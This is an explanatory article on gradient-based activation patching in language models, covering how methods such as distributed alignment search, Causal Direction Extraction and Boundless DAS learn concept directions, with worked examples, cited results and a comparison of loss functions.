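# Learning causal feature directions in language models by gradient-based activation patching

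## Language model states, directions and activation patching

Gradient-based activation patching is a family of methods for finding the part of a language model's internal state that represents a given concept, such as grammatical number or gender. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in the concept, copies part of the state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match. To choose which part to copy, an optimiser starts from a random direction in the space of states and adjusts it by gradient descent until the copy has the intended effect.

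The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. The main examples are distributed alignment search (DAS) and Causal Direction Extraction (CDE). Fabien Roger proposed CDE while at SaferAI, an organisation that audits AI models. Both methods rely on particular assumptions about how a language model stores information while it processes text.

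### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it then produces a score, the logit, and a higher logit means a more likely continuation. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each by the total turns them into probabilities:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{o_a}}{\sum_v e^{o_v}}$$

Here $o_a$ is the logit of token $a$ and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The full list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. Since the sum is the same for every token, it cancels in a ratio, which leaves

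$$\log \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = o_a - o_b.$$

This is the log odds of $a$ over $b$. It is convenient when only two answers matter, because it does not depend on the logits of the other tens of thousands of tokens.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position and updates it layer by layer. The vector begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers fixed during training. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step like this, leaving out some rescaling operations:

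$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention part moves information between token positions, and $h'_\ell$ is the state after its output is added. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then works on each position separately. So the state after layer 10 is the embedding plus everything the first ten layers added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a final rescaling and a linear map (the unembedding) turn the vector at the last position into logits.

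The layers of a language model communicate only through the residual stream. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) therefore describe the stream as an information bottleneck in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks. A fact about the input can affect the output only if it is present at some token position in every layer, so patching can intercept any such fact by overwriting the stream.

The other property is that individual coordinates have no special status. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and writes back through another, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate those maps to match, and get the same model. Elhage and colleagues describe such a stream as having no privileged basis. So there is no particular reason to expect "plural" to be represented by coordinate 2,071. If it has a simple location at all, the more natural candidate is a direction, meaning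 a weighted mix of all the coordinates.

### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Its best-known early evidence is from 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of a recurrent network, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". This suggests that adding a single gender vector to "king" gives a vector near "queen". Such regularities hold for only some analogies. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of these analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

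The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, that models represent all their features as directions, and a weak form, that they represent some features this way. The strong form looks false. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Plenty of evidence supports the weak form, including evidence from gender and plurality, but it's hard to refute because any counterexample can count as one of the features that aren't linear.

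Results also depend on how the researcher defines the concept. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers reading the internal state were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of inputs, and every claim about a learned direction is limited in this way.

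What would it mean for a direction to carry a concept? Let $d$ be a vector of length one. Any state $h$ splits into two pieces:

$$h = (d^\top h)\,d + r$$

The number $d^\top h$ measures how far the state extends along $d$, and $r$ is the remainder, perpendicular to $d$. Fabien Roger defines $d$ as encoding a concept at a given layer if the component along $d$ carries only information about the concept and $r$ carries only information about everything else.

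This definition implies that if two inputs, such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", differ only in gender, their remainders are the same and the whole difference lies along $d$. Replacing the component along $d$ in one run with the component from the other should then make the first run's predictions match the second's. This test is somewhat weaker than the definition, because a direction can pass even if the remainders differ, provided that later layers don't use the difference. The test also can't detect when a direction carries gender together with something else, because nothing else varies between the two sentences.

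### Patching a whole state

The simplest version of the experiment copies the entire state, so no direction has to be chosen. Arora and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with the inputs "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". Both inputs end with the plural "senators", so a model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would get the first one wrong.

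Let the first sentence be the base input, whose run the experimenter will change, and the second the source input, which supplies the replacement. The site is the place where the replacement happens: a layer, and one or more token positions. Here it could be the state after layer 6 at the position of "author" or "authors". Whole-state patching then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the source input and store the state at the site.
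2. Run it on the base input and record the logits.
3. Run it on the base input again, overwrite the state at the site with the stored one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.

The input text in the third run still has the singular "author", so if the prediction shifts towards "are", the copied state contained something that differs between the two sentences and that later layers use. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the same procedure with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", testing whether a patch restores "Paris". Activation patching is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, and many papers call the source run "clean" and the base run "corrupted".

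To measure the shift, let $z$ be the log odds of the source answer over the base answer, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Some invented numbers show how the bookkeeping works. Suppose $z$ is −2 on the base input, so that "is" is about seven times as probable as "are", and +3 on the source input, where "are" is about twenty times as probable as "is". The total effect $T$ is the change in $z$ from switching the whole input:

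$$T = z(\text{source}) - z(\text{base}) = 3 - (-2) = 5$$

Now suppose that the patched run gives $z = 1$. The log odds ratio, which is the score that Arora and colleagues use, is the change that the patch produced:

$$z(\text{patched}) - z(\text{base}) = 1 - (-2) = 3$$

The patch moved the answer 60% of the way. A log odds ratio of zero would mean that the patch did nothing, and a log odds ratio of $T$ would mean that it moved these two answers as far as replacing the sentence would.

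The fraction of $T$ that a whole-state patch recovers depends on the site. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only in the embedding of the noun ("author" or "authors"), so replacing that vector recovers all of $T$. A few layers later, attention has copied information about the subject to the words after it, and a patch at the noun doesn't change those copies. After the last layer, only a patch at the final position has an effect, because the model computes the logits from the state there.

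Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that patching the final position after the last layer always gives exactly $T$, as does patching every position of a single layer at once if the two inputs have the same length and line up token for token. In both cases, everything the model computes after the patch depends only on the patched states and on things that are identical in both runs, such as the weights, so the patched run must produce the source run's output.

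Patching a single position in the middle of the network comes with no such guarantee. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B processes two movie reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. At layer 2, patching just one of those words has roughly half the effect of patching the entire layer, because the other word still reaches the output unchanged. The effect can also be too large. In Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and verb positions of a similar task gave about 120% of $T$ at layer 14 and 122% at layer 15. Mixing states from two sentences creates a condition that neither sentence produces by itself, so the output need not fall between theirs. This happened in only one of the seven models they checked, but it shows that a patch at such a site can have an effect above $T$ even without any training.

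### Decodable information and used information

Researchers can also look for a concept in a state with a probe, which takes less compute and was for years the usual method. They collect states from many inputs, label each one (singular or plural, say), and train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the state. If the probe is linear, its weights also give a direction. High accuracy shows that the information can be decoded from the state, but not whether the model uses it.

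*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a toy network in which a probe can recover a value from a unit that has no effect on the output. The network takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its three hidden units compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and its output copies the second unit. For the input (2, 3, 4), the hidden units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit would recover $i+j$ perfectly, but patching any value into that unit leaves the output at 9. The network therefore does not compute its output by adding $k$ to the value in the first unit, as the probe result might suggest.

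*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that sentence representations in trained networks can encode linguistic properties that the task did not require. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes easily recovered the count from the states at the objects' positions, but patching those states no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, but patching the same positions flipped the answer, so a search guided by probe accuracy would have picked the wrong layer.

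Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a truthfulness probe relies on with those that affect the answers of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the direction of a linear probe into features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random ones. Removing 54 shared features flipped 27%.

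Some of that gap comes from the design, since the shared features were chosen because the answer is sensitive to them. The gap also narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Still, the features that ranked highly only for the probe moved the probe's reading about five times as far as the shared features did, while changing fewer answers. A probe's direction seems to mix features the model uses with features that merely correlate with the label.

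Lee and colleagues describe the distinction as one between how a representation is formed, from input to state, and how it is used, from state to output. Probes address only formation, so studying use requires changing the state and observing the effect on the output. One option is to delete the information, but as Barez and colleagues point out, an unchanged output does not prove that the model did not use what was deleted, because it may have a second copy elsewhere. Patching instead tests whether supplying the information is enough to change the answer.

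Whole-state patching can establish that number information passes through the "authors" position at layer 6, but the state it copies has thousands of coordinates (4,096 in GPT-J, the main model in Roger's experiments) and carries over every difference between the two runs at that position. If the linear representation hypothesis holds there, replacing only the component along one direction should have the same effect. A probe's direction is one candidate, though the evidence above gives little reason to expect it to be the best. Methods that learn a direction by gradient descent instead search for one that, when patched, makes the model behave as if the concept had changed.

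## Learning a direction by gradient descent through a patch

Whole-state patching moves the base run's state all the way to the source run's state. A patch along a direction moves it only as far as the two states differ along that direction. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the states that the base and source runs compute at a site, and let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference. For a vector $d$ of length one, the patched state is

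$$h' = h_b + (d^\top \Delta)\,d$$

Suppose that states had only two coordinates, with $h_b = (1, 2)$ and $h_s = (3, 1)$, so that $\Delta = (2, -1)$. For $d = (0.6, 0.8)$,

$$d^\top \Delta = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

$$h' = (1, 2) + 0.4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.24, 2.32)$$

The base state has a component of 2.2 along $d$, while the source and patched states both have 2.6. Along the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, the component is −0.4 for both the base and patched states and 1.8 for the source state. So the patch copied the source's component along $d$ and left the perpendicular component unchanged. It also raised the second coordinate from 2 to 2.32, although that coordinate is 1 in the source state. A patch along a badly chosen direction can give the later layers a state that resembles neither run.

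Since $d$ appears twice in the formula, replacing it with $-d$ changes nothing. Training therefore finds a line but doesn't determine which end of it is "plural".

### The training loop

To learn $d$ at one site, a researcher needs a set of contrastive pairs and a model whose weights stay frozen throughout. The procedure is short:

1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length one. This is the starting $d$.
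2. Run the model on a source input and store the state at the site.
3. Run the model on the base input. At the site, replace $h_b$ with $h'$ and let the remaining layers compute.
4. Compute a loss, a number that says how far the output is from a target, such as the source input's answer.
5. Backpropagate the loss to $d$.
6. Move $d$ a small step against the gradient and rescale it to length one.
7. Repeat from step 2 with the next pairs, until the loss stops falling or the data run out.

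Step 5 works because the patch consists of additions and multiplications, so the loss is a differentiable function of $d$. The same $d$ is used for every pair, which stops the optimiser from fitting a separate direction to each pair. Many implementations, including Tanyel and Ayvaz's, replace the rescaling in step 6 by optimising a free vector $v$ and patching along $v/\lVert v\rVert$, which always has length one.

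Training can be quick. Arora and colleagues sample 200 pairs for each task, add the same pairs with base and source swapped, and train once on the resulting 400 in batches of four, which makes 100 updates. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, the log odds ratio averaged over the benchmark is 0.02 for the random starting direction, 7.2 after 25 updates, and about 7.6 after all 100. With a learning rate one fifth as large, the average reaches only 5.6 after 100 updates. A low score after a fixed number of updates can therefore be due to the optimiser rather than the model.

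### What the gradient contains

The gradient with respect to $d$ has a simple form, and it says a good deal about what training will find. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the state at the site, taken at the patched state $h'$. Now change $d$ by a small vector $\varepsilon$. Ignoring terms in $\varepsilon^2$, the patched state changes by

$$\delta h' = (d^\top \Delta)\,\varepsilon + (\varepsilon^\top \Delta)\,d$$

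The loss changes by $g^\top \delta h'$, which is

$$(d^\top \Delta)(g^\top \varepsilon) + (d^\top g)(\Delta^\top \varepsilon)$$

Everything that multiplies $\varepsilon$ is the gradient:

$$\nabla_d L = (d^\top \Delta)\,g + (d^\top g)\,\Delta$$

The gradient has two terms because $d$ determines both how much of the difference between the runs the patch picks up and which way the state moves. Once a patch is lowering the loss, the term in $g$ turns $d$ towards the change of state that lowers the loss fastest, which depends on the later layers. The term in $\Delta$ turns $d$ towards the difference between the two inputs' states, which depends on the earlier layers.

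The two-coordinate example makes the mixing visible. Let the loss fall by 1 for every unit added to the first coordinate and ignore the second coordinate, so that $g = (-1, 0)$. Then $d^\top g = -0.6$, and the gradient is

$$0.4 \times (-1, 0) - 0.6 \times (2, -1) = (-1.6, 0.6)$$

A step of 0.1 against the gradient gives $(0.76, 0.74)$, or about $(0.72, 0.70)$ after rescaling. With this new $d$, the patch raises the first coordinate from 1 to 1.53, compared with 1.24 for the old $d$. If the steps continue, $d$ settles at about $(0.97, -0.23)$, exactly halfway in angle between $(1, 0)$, the direction that the output responds to, and the direction of $\Delta$. The patch then raises the first coordinate to 3.12, slightly above the source state's value of 3. A later section explains this kind of excess.

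Training on a real model averages over many pairs, each with its own $g$ and $\Delta$, but the learned direction is still a compromise between the output's sensitivity and the inputs' differences. Reading it as the place where the model stores gender assumes that the two align there, and they may not. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out that a direction can combine two unrelated directions, one that differs between the inputs and one that affects the output.

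The formula also shows that if $d$ were perpendicular to both $g$ and $\Delta$, the gradient would be zero and training would never begin. A random initial direction is almost never exactly perpendicular to them, but in 4,096 dimensions its cosine with any given vector is typically around 1/64, so the first gradients are small. Training still progresses because Adam, the usual optimiser, divides its steps by the recent size of the gradient.

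### Choosing the layer and the positions

A learned direction is specific to the layer where it was trained, so a gender direction from layer 7 cannot simply be reused at layer 20. Fabien Roger trained CDE separately at five layers of the 28-layer GPT-J and found that directions for the same concept could have low cosine similarity at different layers. The directions seemed to change gradually through the network.

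The narrowest choice within a layer is to patch a single token position. Arora and colleagues divide each sentence template into regions, such as the subject or the verb, and learn one direction for the last token of every region at every layer. They align by region because the two inputs can have different numbers of tokens, so copying from position 5 to position 5 would often match up the wrong words. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, with the tokenisers of six small models, 62–66% of the gender-agreement pairs have the patched token at different absolute positions in the two sentences. When the relevant phrase covers several tokens, another option is to patch a pooled state for the whole phrase, as *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) does.

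The widest choice is to patch every position. Roger uses one direction for the whole sentence but computes the amount to add, $d^\top \Delta_t$, separately at each position $t$. The gradient is then the sum of the expression above over all positions. Patching every position doesn't require knowing in advance where the concept sits, and it also covers copies that attention has already moved to other words. However, success then gives little evidence about where the information is. Success at a single position does locate the information, but failure is ambiguous, since the direction may be fine and the concept may have reached the output through another token.

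### More than one direction

A concept may need more than one dimension. Let $P$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The patch becomes

$$h' = h_b + P P^\top \Delta$$

With $k = 1$, the formula gives the patch along $d$. When $k$ equals the full dimension of the state, $PP^\top$ is the identity and the formula gives whole-state patching. The columns of $P$ have to be perpendicular so that no part of $\Delta$ counts twice.

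A larger $k$ makes a working patch easier to find but harder to interpret. Roger notes that using several directions increases the risk of copying other information along with the target concept. Arora and colleagues consider one direction enough for their concepts, which have two values each. Recent work on grammar, such as *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), follows them.

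### Distributed alignment search

DAS came out of research on whether neural networks implement particular algorithms, and it was originally designed to do more than learn one direction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) starts with a high-level causal model, a small program with named intermediate variables. The hypothesis is that the network computes the same variables, each in its own subspace.

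One of their programs takes four objects $w, x, y, z$ and checks whether the statements $w = x$ and $y = z$ are both true or both false. Its intermediate variables are the two equalities. For the base input (A, A, B, C), the left equality is true and the right one is false, so the program outputs "false". For the source input (D, E, F, F), the left equality is false and the right one is true, so it also outputs "false". Copying only the left equality's value from source to base makes both equalities false, and the program then outputs "true". If the network works like the program, patching the subspace for the left equality should make it output "true" as well, although it outputs "false" for each input without the patch.

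These counterfactual answers are the training targets. In the contrastive pairs of Arora and colleagues, the base and source sentences differ only in the variable under study, so the counterfactual answer is the source sentence's next word. DAS for a single grammatical feature therefore reduces to the simple loop above.

The original DAS learns an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates the state into new coordinates. The researcher assigns a block of these coordinates to each variable. A patch rotates both states, copies the block from source to base, and rotates the result back with $R^{-1}$. For a single variable, this is the same as the patch with $P$. The full rotation is useful when there are several variables, because it keeps their subspaces perpendicular.

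Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters using a network with two hidden units that computes "and". The hidden units' values are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if those values sum to more than 1.8. The values are −0.34 and 0.94 for the base input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for the source input (1, 1). Copying the first unit's value from the source run into the base run gives a sum of 1.54, so the network outputs "false", but the program outputs "true" when its first input is changed to 1. Patching along the direction $(0.94, 0.34)$ gives 1.88 and the correct output. Each unit mixes the two inputs, so someone who tested only individual units would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent the inputs separately.

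The main score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network's answer matches the program's. On a small network trained for the equality task, DAS reached 100% in the first layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Geiger and colleagues also tried assigning the variables to groups of individual neurons. The best assignment found by brute-force search reached 60%, and the one they got by rounding the learned rotation to the nearest such assignment reached 73%. A rival program that stores the identity of the first object instead of the equalities scored about 50% in that layer, so DAS could not fit just any hypothesis. These scores are the best of three runs, on the training data.

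The second experiment used BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. The program has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". At layer 9, with 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable, DAS again reached 100%. Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the entailment subspace and found that it split almost perfectly (97–98%) into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The network had stored the two words there but had not yet computed the relation between them. The same test on the equality network stayed at chance. So without a follow-up experiment of this kind, even a perfect score doesn't establish whether a subspace holds a variable or only the inputs for computing it.

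Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, which answer the equality task at chance. DAS could not raise accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take the result as a sign that DAS can't create new behaviour from random structure. This seems more reassuring for small networks than for language models, whose states have thousands of dimensions to search.

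### Learning the size of the subspace

The researcher has to choose $k$ by hand in ordinary DAS. Trying every value takes too much compute, since a state with 1,024 dimensions would need 1,024 training runs. Gradient descent can't adjust $k$ directly, because $k$ is a whole number and can't change by a small amount.

Boundless DAS replaces the whole number with a soft boundary. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, give each rotated coordinate $i$ a weight between 0 and 1:

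$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_1}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - i}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the learned boundaries of the variable's block. Each patched coordinate is $m_i$ times the source value plus $1 - m_i$ times the base value. The temperature $\beta$ controls how blurred the boundaries are, and it falls from 50 to 0.1 during training. With boundaries at 0 and 400, for example, the weight $m_i$ starts at 0.88 for coordinate 300 and 0.12 for coordinate 500, and ends at practically 1 and 0. For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1, so the scores come from an ordinary patch.

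Wu and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt gives a price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and an amount, and Alpaca should say yes only if the amount is in the range. It gets 85% of these right. A program with one variable, for whether the amount is above the lower bound, reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 90% at its best site, and a program with a variable for each bound reached 86%. Two other programs that also solve the task, one based on the midpoint of the range and one on the range as a single unit, reached 70% and 72%. When they trained on one price range and tested on another, the best score did not drop.

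Where training succeeded, each variable took up 5–10% of the state, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions in Alpaca. That is far more than a single direction, even though the variables are binary, like singular versus plural. The loss does not reward a small subspace, so fewer dimensions might also work.

Wu and colleagues also ran Boundless DAS on an untrained model of the same architecture. It reached 69% accuracy at some positions, but always answering with the more common label would give 66%. It also found a subspace that made the untrained model produce "dog" and "give" in place of "yes" and "no". The untrained model's scores all fell to zero when the prompt was changed, whereas Alpaca's held up, so testing on new inputs is an essential part of the method.

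Such a test can also give poor results on a trained model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic at two stages of a model's training. The learned subspaces filled about half of the 4,096 dimensions, but patching them produced the right counterfactual answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of new problems. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the site was wrong, the carry is not in a linear subspace there, or the search failed.

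*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) learns the size another way, by learning a table that assigns each rotated coordinate to one of several variables or to a group that patches never change.

### Repeated runs and cost

Gradient descent can get stuck in a poor local optimum, so most researchers train from several random starts. How they combine the runs affects what the score means. Geiger and colleagues and Wu and colleagues report the best of three, which is suited to testing whether a good subspace exists but favours lucky runs. Tanyel and Ayvaz report the average of three, which reflects what the method typically finds. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* picks the best of three on one set of problems and reports its score on another, so that luck in the selection doesn't inflate the reported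 score.

Comparing the directions learned in different runs also helps. Roger reports that CDE was much more consistent from run to run than RLACE, a method that looks for the direction whose removal stops linear classifiers from telling two classes apart. Consistency suggests that the loss has a single good solution, but it does not show that the model uses this solution, since a flaw in the training pairs would bias every run in the same way.

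The reported costs vary with how much the method has to learn:

| Work | Model | What training adjusts | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabien (CDE) | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | one direction (4,096 numbers) | about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU |
| Arora and colleagues | nine Pythia models, up to 6.9 billion | one direction per layer and region | about 400 hours for the whole benchmark, including six other methods |
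| Tanyel and Ayvaz | fourteen models, up to 32 billion | one direction per task, loss and starting point | 1–14 hours per model for the last state before the output |
| Geiger and colleagues | small equality network; BERT | a rotation matrix | 502 and 1,105 seconds per layer |
| Wu and colleagues | Alpaca, 7 billion | a rotation matrix (16.8 million numbers) and boundaries | about 1.5 hours per alignment on one A100 GPU |

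The size of the rotation matrix grows with the square of the state's dimension. A matrix covering ten of Alpaca's token positions together would have 1.6 billion entries, too many for Wu and colleagues to fit on a GPU. A matrix of only the $k$ directions that the patch needs has $k$ entries per dimension of the state, so learning a single direction takes little memory or computation even in a large model. Most of the computation then goes into running the model, twice forwards and once backwards for every pair.

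### Attribution patching is a different method

Attribution patching has a confusingly similar name, and it also multiplies a gradient by $\Delta$. But it learns nothing. It estimates what whole-state patching would do without actually patching. If $w$ is the gradient of the log odds $z$ with respect to the state in the unpatched base run, the estimate is

$$z(\text{patched}) - z(\text{base}) \approx w^\top \Delta$$

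Exact patching needs a new run of the model for every component and position. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches with two forward passes and one backward pass. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster for patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly as the state moves from $h_b$ to $h_s$, but the change is often nonlinear. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with exact effects for the connections between a model's components and found only a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with the estimates about twice as large as the exact effects. In one connection that the paper examined closely, the effect levelled off as the patch grew, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect.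 The estimates can also be too small. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe two kinds of failure that make important components look unimportant, and propose a fix for each.

Reliability also differs between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and exact effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), most of the error is a quadratic term that one extra calculation can correct. The error may also be concentrated in a few places. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80% of the error in GPT-2 to four components.

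Nanda recommends using attribution patching to find candidates and exact patching to check them. Attribution patching is less useful for the directions discussed here, because Nanda found the approximation poor for whole residual-stream states, where $\Delta$ is large. Training a direction avoids this problem because it uses the gradient only to choose the next small step, then runs the model with the new patch and measures the real output. Whether the learned direction is meaningful depends much more on what the loss rewards than on approximation error.

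## Loss functions for the patched output

The training loop works with any loss that is a differentiable function of the patched run's output. Interchange intervention accuracy, the main score for DAS, doesn't qualify because it only records which answer ranks first. A small change to $d$ usually leaves it unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a patched run's output typically lies between the outputs of the two unpatched runs. Training needs a loss that measures this partial success. They also advise caution with discrete or overly sharp measures even when nothing is trained.

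Losses for the patched output differ mainly in their target. Some compare the patched run's next-token distribution with the source run's. Others depend on one or two answers, and either reward the largest possible effect or penalize deviation from a chosen effect size. Below, $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ in the source run and $q_v$ is its probability in the patched run.

### KL divergence in both orders

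The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $Q$ is from a distribution $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, because the first distribution supplies the weights in the sum.

Suppose that only two tokens have any probability. The source run gives them 0.90 and 0.10, and the patched run gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Then

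$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.99} + 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.01} = 0.144$$

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.90} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.10} = 0.071$$

The patched run gives almost no probability to a token that should have a 10% chance, and $D(P\,\|\,Q)$, which puts the source run first, penalizes this error twice as much as $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ does. The gap widens as the error grows. If the patched run gives the token a probability of only 0.0001, $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ rises to 0.60, but $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ reaches 0.10 and cannot exceed 0.105 however small that probability gets.

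With the roles reversed, the source run gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the patched run gives 0.90 and 0.10. The patch makes an unlikely token ten times too probable, and the two divergences swap values. $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ therefore heavily penalizes a patch that loses tokens which are plausible in the source run, and $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ one that makes implausible tokens probable.

CDE minimises the sum of both orders, averaged over the contrastive pairs. For one pair, the sum simplifies to

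$$D(P\,\|\,Q) + D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_v (p_v - q_v)(\ln p_v - \ln q_v)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.216, and swapping the two runs doesn't change it. Each token contributes the difference in its probability times the difference in its log probability, which is never negative. A token adds much to the loss only if both differences are sizeable. One whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001 becomes ten times as likely but adds only 0.0002.

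Fabien Roger compares whole distributions because they carry more information than the probability of a single token, and because the dataset takes less work to build when nobody has to write down the right answer for each sentence. For example, many continuations become slightly more or less likely after "but her favorite color is" than after the same phrase with "his", and all of these differences provide training signal. Comparing the probabilities of single tokens also worked. Roger chose the symmetrised version of the loss to penalise both kinds of error, but had no strong opinion about this choice.

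The gradients give a further reason to avoid using $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ alone. With respect to the patched run's logit for token $v$, they are

$$\frac{\partial D(P\,\|\,Q)}{\partial o_v} = q_v - p_v$$

$$\frac{\partial D(Q\,\|\,P)}{\partial o_v} = q_v\left(\ln\frac{q_v}{p_v} - D(Q\,\|\,P)\right)$$

The second expression contains the factor $q_v$, so it is very small for a token whose probability the patch has pushed close to zero. For the token that fell from 0.10 to 0.0001, it is about 140 times smaller than the first. Optimising only $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ would therefore do little to restore that token's probability. The symmetrised sum keeps the stronger gradient from the first expression.

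The main weakness of this target is that it includes every difference between the source and base inputs. If the two sentences also differ in tense, the loss falls when the patch copies tense as well as gender. Replacing every state in a layer gives a loss of zero without isolating any feature. The optimiser avoids this solution only because the patch is restricted to a single direction.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

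KL divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to something that is possible under $P$. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so for language models the value is finite but can be very large. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P + Q)$$

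$M$ gives every token at least half the probability that $P$ or $Q$ gives it, so the ratio inside each logarithm is at most 2. The divergence therefore stays below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. For the distributions (0.90, 0.10) and (0.99, 0.01), the divergence is 0.022.

*Quantifying the Reconstructability of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models* (2026) uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to track how a distribution over possible methods shifts as new information arrives. It uses this rather than KL divergence because KL is asymmetric and can grow without bound. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare a model's answers with people's, with base-2 logarithms and a square root to give a distance between 0 and 1. It also merges all tokens outside a list of answers into one category, "other", so that the individual probabilities of thousands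 of irrelevant words don't affect the result.

CDAS, a 2026 variant of DAS, trains its patch to minimise the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the patched run's next-token distribution and the source run's. Bao and colleagues, who created CDAS, argue that losses which maximise the probability of an answer make interventions prone to overfitting, according to Tanyel and Ayvaz. They call the source run's distribution "a weaker but more faithful supervision signal".

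The target and the conditions for reaching it are the same as in CDE. If the concept changes the state along the same direction in every pair, a patch along that direction reproduces each source run exactly, so either divergence is zero. Real pairs also vary in other ways. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that when this variation affects the output, the direction that minimizes the divergence can shift away from the shared one, and the resulting effect on the two answers can be too large or too small.

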